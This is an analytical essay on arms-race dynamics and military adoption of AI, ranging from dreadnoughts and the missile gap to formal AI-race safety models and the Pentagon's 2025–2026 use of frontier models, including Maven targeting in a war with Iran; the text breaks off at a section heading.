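HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including the many Britain already had, so Germany could hope to catch up by building the new type. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, and the government ordered eight large warships of the new type that year instead of four. The extra German ships that the Admiralty feared did not appear. This fits the security dilemma well, since uncertainty about Germany's pace led Britain to build faster.

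The events of 1912 fit less well. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain and Germany would both stop building for a year, and Germany refused. Baliga and Sjöström say the refusal triggered an arms race, though both countries had already been building dreadnoughts for years. If Germany had been building mainly out of fear, a mutual pause should have appealed to it. But a pause would have preserved Britain's lead, so Germany could have refused it without wanting a war. Some historians blame the race on mutual distrust, but the refusal is at least as consistent with Germany wanting to overtake Britain, which reassurance would not have stopped.

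### Bombers and missiles that were not there

The missile gap is a clearer test, because we now know fairly well what the rival was doing. In the mid-1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building a large force of long-range bombers. Bird and Bird describe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, how evidence disproved this "bomber gap". That correction helped to create the mistaken belief in a missile gap, because analysts presumed that the Soviets had cut their bomber programmes in favour of missiles, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

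In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs it would deploy. They corrected their estimates most sharply in a joint *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the State Department later published. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the true numbers for 1961 as four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

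| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| 1960, Air Force view | About 200 |
| 1960, Army and Navy view | About 50 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 |
| **Actual number** | **4** |

Analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about production. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but American defence planners needed them. Because analysts could not watch most of the Soviet Union, they concluded that missiles might have been deployed even though they had found no evidence of it. The armed services' estimates also matched their interests. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, consistently gave the highest estimates. The weapon's advocates, who often supplied *p* in the single-state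 example, helped to supply *q* here as well.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting of mass production. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had in fact decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs while they developed a smaller one. In the terms of the example, the United States mistook a Soviet trial for a commitment. American officials responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

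The fear was reasonable, because if *L* is as large as losing a nuclear war, even a slight chance that the rival is rushing justifies haste. With *L* at 1,000, the United States would have had to be more than 98 per cent sure of Soviet restraint before waiting made sense. It therefore needed proof that the missiles were absent across a vast country, which aircraft could not supply. President Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights, and by September 1961 satellites and a Soviet informant had largely settled the question.

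But most of the American build-up came after the United States learned the truth, when it had 40 ICBMs. By 1965 it had over 1,000. Some of this growth came from programmes that began out of fear and were hard to stop, and the September 1961 estimate still predicted that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers within a few years. Uncertainty explains the hurried start of the American programme much better than its final size.

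### Races that make accidents likelier

The harm from haste so far has been a wasted reorganisation, which falls on the state that rushes. Haste may also cause an accident that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

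Take two teams with *e* = 1. Their choices depend on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety of *μ*/2, or full safety if *μ* is 2 or more. Trimming safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also adds risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, and these effects balance at *μ*/2.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.
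- If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, again up to 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety of 0.3, because a rival that abandoned safety completely would only draw level.

The chance of disaster is then:

| Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
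| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk here because it changes when the winner takes large risks. If capabilities are secret, the winner does so only when both teams happen to be weak. If they are public, it does so whenever the two teams are close in capability, which is much more common at a high *μ*. Lower enmity can reverse the result. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if capabilities are secret and 67 per cent if they are public.

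Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which chance has no effect on who wins.

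With luck included, knowledge of a rival often makes the race safer. In the main example, which has high enmity, public capabilities are riskier than secret ones only when decisiveness is above about 6. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. Two states that can see they are close still cut corners, but they become careful again quickly as luck starts to matter, because a little less safety no longer ensures victory. In a secret race the typical gap between winner and loser is wider, so a little luck changes the odds less and the states become careful more slowly. The two papers therefore agree about highly decisive races, and the remaining question is how decisive a given race is.

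Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical support that is suggestive at best. They contrast the missile race, which was dangerous because the United States wrongly thought itself far behind, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states can see that racing would be futile. But the danger in the missile race came from a larger arsenal rather than carelessly built missiles, so it is only a loose test of their model. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government spent far more and went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, the explanation is rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war, which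 would have raised enmity.

Both models also fix each side's capability in advance, so they can show how carefully states race but not whether they will start. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes another model, in which a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that research on capability gaps also found that a wide gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high. A state that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster has little to lose by taking risks.

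Openness can also make an attack more likely. In a separate model in *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small state faces a large one that may be either fearful or greedy. Proof that the small state is armed provokes a fearful large state, and proof that it is unarmed tempts a greedy one. The small state may be safest if the large state can't tell whether it is armed, and mandatory inspections could then cause an attack. This special case requires real doubt about the large state's motives. If everyone knew that the large state was only fearful, an unarmed small state would invite inspectors.

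### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more competing states. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. Bloomberg Government identified $5 billion of American military research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, which Scharre thinks is far too little to count as an arms race. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

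His later figure is only slightly higher. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and called the contest with China an "adoption competition". On a budget of about $850 billion, that would be about $8.5 billion. AI spending would then have grown by about 11 per cent a year since 2020, or 6 to 7 per cent after inflation, which falls between Wallace's normal rate and his arms-race rate. Both figures are rough and may not count the same things, so they are weak evidence of how fast spending grew, but they do confirm that AI was not driving the defence budget as a whole.

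The spending test was designed for contests in which states pile up weapons of a known kind, and it may miss races to be first with a new one. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, at 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. The United States was then spending more than a third of its GDP on the war, so the project took about 1 per cent of military spending, which is also Scharre's figure for AI. The test would therefore exclude the race for the atomic bomb, so it can't show that a competition over AI is harmless. Military budgets also leave out most spending on AI, which is private, as Scharre acknowledges.

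Scharre worries that competition will push each side to automate more of its operations to keep pace with the other, until commanders can no longer control how a war escalates. Stock exchanges halt trading when automated traders cause a sudden crash, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. He also worries that armed forces will skip tests if they believe they are in a race. His best example is the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the pressure there came from a funding deadline, so armed forces evidently can skip tests even without a rival.

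Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI advocates are using talk of an arms race to justify weaker safety standards in military systems. They point out that American engineers developed methods for setting limits on acceptable risk during the Cold War, when there really was an arms race. If they are right, the phrase "arms race" does harm even where it is inaccurate, which is also Scharre's reason for avoiding it.

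The strongest support for "adoption competition" is that a lead in AI models does not automatically become a lead in war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose theory of adoption capacity makes the same distinction, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 (*Trump's Pivot to Putin*) that American companies might make the breakthroughs while their government adopted them slowly, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. In the race models' terms, the military contest would then have low decisiveness even if the contest between companies did not. Cutting corners to be a few months ahead would gain little, and showing a rival one's progress would usually reduce the danger.

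Progress in adopting AI is hard to show. Scharre told Rodriguez that a state can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but may not find out whose swarming software is better until they fight. In 1961, satellite photographs could show that supposed Soviet launchers did not exist, but photographs cannot do the same for software. Armed forces will have to judge a rival mostly by its purchases, exercises and public claims, which do not reliably show whether it is testing a technology or has committed to it.

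## Which past technology does frontier AI most resemble?

Because states can see little of their rivals' progress, forecasters rely heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies. The choice of comparison largely determines the forecast, so it needs testing like any other assumption.

| If frontier AI resembles | Armed forces should expect |
|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | A short race to one decisive capability, with a large reward for finishing first |
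| The aircraft carrier | About twenty years of trials, and a lead for the service that experiments most and promotes its experimenters |
| The tank | Rivals with similar equipment, and an advantage for whoever has the better method |
| Precision strike | Early proof that it works, then decades of waiting for cheap versions, networks and training |
| Electricity | Many modest uses, slow gains, and an advantage for countries with a strong civilian industry |

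### Horowitz's two scenarios

Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to any weapon. The same techniques can steer a vehicle, sort drone video or help a headquarters coordinate a battle. An armed drone flown by a remote pilot could look identical from the outside to one controlled by an algorithm. In a later interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz was asked what would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, and he replied that AI is "not a specific widget".

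His forecast depends on where militarily useful AI comes from. If armed forces need much the same algorithms that companies sell, those companies will spread them around the world and nobody will keep a lead for long. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted fast shipping. The Prussian army still gained an advantage by being the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, but others copied it. If AI spreads the same way, rivals with software of similar quality might compete on numbers, for instance with large swarms of cheap drones.

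But the most valuable military uses may have no civilian counterpart. No company sells software for running a battle at machine speed, and military software must also withstand hacking and deception. A rival would have to steal or rebuild such a system, so the first state to have one could stay ahead for longer. Horowitz expected pressure to race either way, since states would fear falling permanently behind if the technology were hard to copy and would have to keep improving theirs to keep up if it spread easily.

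By 2026 parts of both scenarios had come true. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nobody can monopolise the ideas behind AI, so states compete over computing power, skilled people and the speed of getting systems into use. Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its outputs. But Horowitz assumed in 2018 that an algorithm would need far less computing once it was trained. Today's systems still need a great deal of computing to run and to adapt to particular military tasks, so a state that has the same model but fewer chips can do less with it.

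Horowitz also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. He thought general AI would resemble a race with a finish line only if the winner could lock in its lead, which he considered unlikely. Frontier models are not narrow, since one model can write software, analyse documents and draft plans. Their breadth strengthens the comparison with electricity, but it also makes the comparison with the atomic bomb harder to dismiss than it was for him.

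### What electricity did for armies and navies

In *Engines of power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who works at the AI company DeepMind, tested the comparison by studying how armed forces adopted electricity. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses throughout the economy, and brings its full benefits only when other things change to suit it. For example, replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.

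In the early twentieth century, people expected electricity to produce new weapons. A magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. Bradley Fiske, an officer who did much to electrify the US Navy, nonetheless wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In practice, electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns. Dreadnoughts could hit distant ships partly because electrical equipment let their crews aim and fire the heavy guns together.

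These uses arrived slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), an earlier version of the article, reports that the British fleet had radio in 1900 but only a patchy network in 1914, and that the German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

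Electricity also made armed forces stronger by making factories more productive. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. In the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that electricity favoured forces with a strong civilian electrical industry. Before 1914 the Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised firms, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few electricians. One of its two main armies at Tannenberg in 1914 had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read its marching orders. Russian submarines came much closer to matching British ones. Ding and Dafoe think this is because submarines needed only a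 small group of specialists, while electricity needed skilled people everywhere.

Their argument contradicts Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology narrows the gap between armed forces. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates getting a technology from using it well, since an army can buy a dynamo without electrifying. The evidence is thin, though, because they compare only two countries, and Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways. The 2021 version adds that Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines, so the submarine comparison isn't clean either.

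A paper by a team at OpenAI, summarised by Laird (2026) in *AI and International Security*, similarly argues that AI will affect security most by changing the foundations of national power, rather than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. OpenAI sells AI and has an obvious interest in governments believing this, but the history of electricity also suggests it.

### Cheap prediction and human judgment

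Other scholars have asked how AI will affect the people who use it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who wrote the history of FalconView, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle on a screen is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters.

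Suppose a commander values destroying a launcher at 10 and counts hitting a civilian lorry as a loss of 90. The commander should fire only if the chance that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 90 per cent. If the loss is 40 instead, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. Better software can estimate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher more accurately, but it can't determine whether the loss should be 40 or 90.

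Cheaper bread raises the demand for butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to raise the demand for judgment and good data in the same way. War often lacks both, so they expect the value of AI to vary by task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do best, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
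| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do best, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond by changing the problem the AI has to solve. An enemy facing software that is good at finding tanks can hide among civilians, feed the software false data or attack the alliance behind it. Weaker states and armed groups responded similarly after the 1991 Gulf War by avoiding the kind of fighting that suited American guided weapons. *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay's later article (2022), concludes that wars with AI will involve considerable uncertainty and constant controversy. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that AI works best where institutions are orderly, so forces that adopt it will probably add procedure and may end up with more administration than they can manage.

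### When the model acts by itself

Goldfarb and Lindsay mostly had in mind software that makes predictions and leaves the decisions to people. The leading models of 2026 can also work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt such agents over the next few years for logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations.

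*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) shows that in complex settings, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends greatly on whether it lets a machine make the decision. Officers used to need a precise rule for each situation before a machine could act alone. An AI agent can take a loosely worded goal and make many of the smaller choices itself. After some failures, a War on the Rocks contributor who commanded airmen at Fort Meade learned to give agents a commander's intent, though the agents are imperfect and "occasionally strange". Some of the judgment therefore moves into the model, and the company that trained the model has already influenced that judgment.

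People still have to check the results. If a system recommends 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to examine each, the checking takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this kind of verification becomes the scarce resource as agents do more. It also argues that keeping a human in the loop is unstable, because each user has a reason to deploy unchecked work. An army that fears its rival is skipping the checks has an even stronger reason than a company.

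Some output is also much harder to check than the rest. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, points out that people can at least in principle verify whether software identified a vehicle correctly, and retrain it if it did not, but they can't do the same with a language model's analysis or plan. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes systems that take over sensing, targeting and parts of judgment. Ideally this would free people for larger choices, but they might stop paying attention instead, and officers could exercise less judgment even as it becomes more valuable.

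Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim therefore holds well for setting goals and checking results, but less well for the decisions in between, which AI agents increasingly make.

### Where the older cases stop fitting

American officers who want a model for adopting AI often look to the aircraft carrier. Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, thinks its history still teaches the value of a specific opponent, realistic experiments and officers who know how to work the bureaucracy. The US Navy had identified Japan as its main Pacific rival as early as 1905. But AI has no single platform, it belongs to no single service, and the armed forces don't lead its development. Daniels expects any near-term transformation to come from something narrower than AI as a whole, such as AI in cyber operations.

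Private companies own the best models and can set terms for their use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict what an armed force does with it, and the Pentagon has already clashed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over such restrictions. Manufacturers had no such control in the three older cases. The US Navy's aviators had their own factory, and Reeves needed no manufacturer's permission to crowd the *Langley*'s deck. The German army did not need the makers' approval to attack France with Czech-built tanks, and Texas Instruments could not tell the US Air Force which bridges to bomb. Armed forces therefore have less freedom to experiment with AI than they had with the older technologies.

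Governments have less bargaining power as customers, too. At the start of 2026, *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported a projection that American cloud companies would spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year, about 70 per cent of an $850 billion defence budget. Companies have since raised their plans.

AI models also improve from month to month. The carrier comparison still fits fairly well, because *Lexington* and *Saratoga* stayed useful through several generations of aircraft. A force could likewise keep its secure computing, usable data and teams of testers as it replaces one model with another. The tank comparison fits less well, because German crews practised from 1935 to 1940 with machines that changed slowly, whereas a force that spent five years perfecting a method around one AI model would have a method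 for an obsolete model. Evidence from war also goes out of date faster with AI. What American airmen learned about laser-guided bombs at Thanh Hoa in 1972 was still true in 1991, but lessons from a war fought with last year's models may be a poor guide to next year's.

AI progress could also make other equipment obsolete. OpenAI imagines AI speeding up research on submarine detection tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress at the old rate, and the newest American missile submarines would face sensors their designers had not expected within the boats' lifetime.

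The seller can also change AI software after the force has bought it. If an update makes an otherwise perfect trial misleading one time in five, the trial in the worked example loses about half its value. But updates can repair a failure cheaply, whereas the Sparrow missile needed new electronics before it worked well, and a carrier with too small a deck stayed too small. Against a dangerous rival, both effects favour buying early, though no update can bring back a regiment the army has disbanded. Updates don't remove the need to involve users. Ding traces accidents such as the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 to software decisions that contractors made long before, with little advice from the people who would use the systems.

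Finally, AI may help with its own adoption, which aircraft and tanks could not do. AI agents can write the software that connects old databases and tutor the soldiers who will use the agents. This changes the forecast based on precision strike the most, because much of that technology's delay came from missing networks and target data. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said in December 2025 that Claude had written all of his own updates to the tool that month. That suggests that AI can speed up work on AI, but speeding up work in an army is harder.

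Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its military effects could take roughly forty years from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, until around the 2050s. If AI halved that delay, the large effects would come in the early 2030s. AI might well shorten the delays from writing software and teaching skills, but it may not shorten those caused by officers' resistance. US Navy captains resisted radio because it let people on shore give them orders, and better radios would have given them more reason to object.

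## How far has the US military adopted frontier AI?

By September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel had tried frontier AI, and planners had used it to pick targets in a war. Doctrine and combat units have changed much less. Because frontier AI has mostly helped American officers with work they were already doing, they have had less reason to object to it than Navy captains had to object to radio.

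### Four suppliers, then eight

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work, under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together the contracts came to less than 0.1% of a defence budget of about $1 trillion. Hiring all four was a cheap way to explore an uncertain technology, much like the parallel projects that RAND recommended to the Air Force, and it left the Pentagon with alternatives if one company dropped out.

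In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a strategy for making the military an "AI first" force. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, he set new deadlines for AI development and told the department to use models whose makers did not restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it could use any model it bought for any purpose its leaders considered lawful.

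Around the start of March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

By then the Pentagon had turned to other suppliers. In May it signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) that the dispute with Anthropic was still going on in October. The Pentagon lost in court but got the terms it wanted from eight other companies, which suggests that a supplier's restriction has little effect if a competitor will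 sell without it.

### Half a million regular users

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would follow (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but staff could not use it until 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok arrived the same day. Nearly seven months is quick for a defence purchase, but the leading AI companies usually replace their models in that time.

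James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at a conference on 22 September that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. He said that 1.7 million had now used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

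Other figures do not fit these well. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal already had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly number higher than Mazol's total since the portal's launch. Mazol may have repeated the July figure. The half-million regular users, about one person in six, are a better guide to adoption than either total, because the totals include anyone who logged in once out of curiosity.

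Most of this use is office work. OpenAI's version is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Congress was asking for about 1,400 reports a year by 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each one, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time staff. That is a useful but tiny saving for an organisation of three million people, and staff would still have to check the drafts.

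Staff had also used the portal to build 100,000 AI agents by April 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the computing power to run it all. He wants the department to match the size of each model to its task. The latest budget request includes $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved by August.

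### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 to develop software that finds objects in images and video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users. Most of its work relied on computer vision (software trained to recognise objects in pictures), but the Pentagon had recently added frontier models, including Claude.

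The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the best summary of Maven's part in the war and is the source of these figures. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, a research organisation. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, supplied the first three figures. The last is a simple average from the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

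| Stage | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision | Under 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed after the addition of Claude | 5,000 |
| Struck in Iran, on average | About 340 |

Maven could have supplied 5,000 targets a day, nearly fifteen times as many as American forces struck on average, so processing speed did not limit the bombing. Aircraft, weapons and commanders' approval presumably did. Speed may still have mattered on the heaviest days, such as when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But it also makes checking harder, since spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take more than a hundred officers a full working day.

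The American military struck a school in Minab, killing more than 175 children and teachers. In press reports, American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November.

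These accounts could all be true. Software that works perfectly will still recommend a school if its records list the building as a military site, and an officer with hundreds of other targets to approve has little time to notice that the record is old. Old records can mislead human planners too, so the Minab strike does not prove that AI made the error more likely. The investigation could settle this by establishing how long the person who approved the strike spent on it. The maker of one of the models does not know whether anyone used it, which is a poor sign for future safety because a company cannot correct a failure it never hears about.

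Steckler argues that Maven increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. His evidence is much better for the last claim, because officers used Maven to do faster what American air planners have done since the 1991 Gulf War. The lack of strategic success may not reflect on Maven, since a bombing campaign can fail politically because it was the wrong campaign, however good its tools were.

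### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as his main example. He also asks which obstacles would disappear if the United States fought a total war against an equally powerful opponent.

| Barrier | Example | What Steckler expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection software performs about 30 per cent worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
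| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for its helicopters | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Managers of a drone programme had to use the services' existing contracts | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but still no substitute for some parts |
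| Testing requirements | The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone flew a year after its contract, then took six more years to win clearance | Shorter tests, with a minimum standard |
| Integration into units | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI update while fighting Houthi forces from Yemen | Still slow, because units must learn new methods |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire in Iraq and Afghanistan | Some steps faster, but commanders still approve the use of force |

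Steckler had first-hand experience of one of these failures. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The task force kept changing its equipment and methods, and it treated drones as useful in their own right.

In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with Shadow drones across its aviation units, but it kept only the equipment and not the approach. The Army chose the Shadow because the drone was familiar, and expected it to act as extra eyes for the helicopter's crew. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could, and Apache crews had no attention to spare for it. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat. The Army continued the pairing until 2025, spending hundreds of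 millions of dollars, and published papers praising it months after announcing its end. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the idea.

The Apache–Shadow pairing fits several of the older explanations of military change. Task Force ODIN, a 2006 Army unit, used a good local method that did not spread intact, as one would expect from Griffin's survey of such cases. The Army also used a new machine to serve an existing elite, as Jensen and his co-authors say the French did with radar. Steckler adds that the Army found it as hard to abandon a bad change as to make a good one. In effect, it ran a ten-year trial and ignored the result, because it rewarded officers for persistence and gave junior leaders no safe way to report failure.

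The Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within two years. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most of these were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Replicator had no budget line of its own because its leaders hoped to avoid creating new bureaucracy. It therefore depended on money from the military services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services picked the drones, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead. Nobody issued new doctrine to the units that received the drones.

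Pentagon leaders have ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal program that the department plans and budgets for over several years. That gives it a better chance of surviving a change of leadership than Replicator had.

The same bureaucracy can move quickly when it has less to work out. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract to build a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon already knew that the design could work and what it was for, because LUCAS was a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, which armed forces had used in large numbers in Ukraine and the Middle East.

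Steckler thinks that a total war would lower most of the barriers but that some would remain. He doubts that the United States could quickly produce missing components, or that units could absorb new methods at once, however urgent the need. His historical evidence is mixed but broadly supports him. American industry expanded enormously in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare before the country joined the fighting, and the B-29 bomber, which was rushed into production, lost more aircraft to engine trouble than to the enemy. He concludes that what the military has built and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it improvises once the war starts. The war with Iran did not come close to testing this, because Iran could not threaten the United States' survival.

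His framework has a weakness when applied to frontier AI, as he partly acknowledges. Software does not have to be manufactured or fly, as a drone does. A reader would not have predicted from the eight barriers alone that well over a million people would log in to GenAI.mil in its first seven months.

### Fewer testers and overseers

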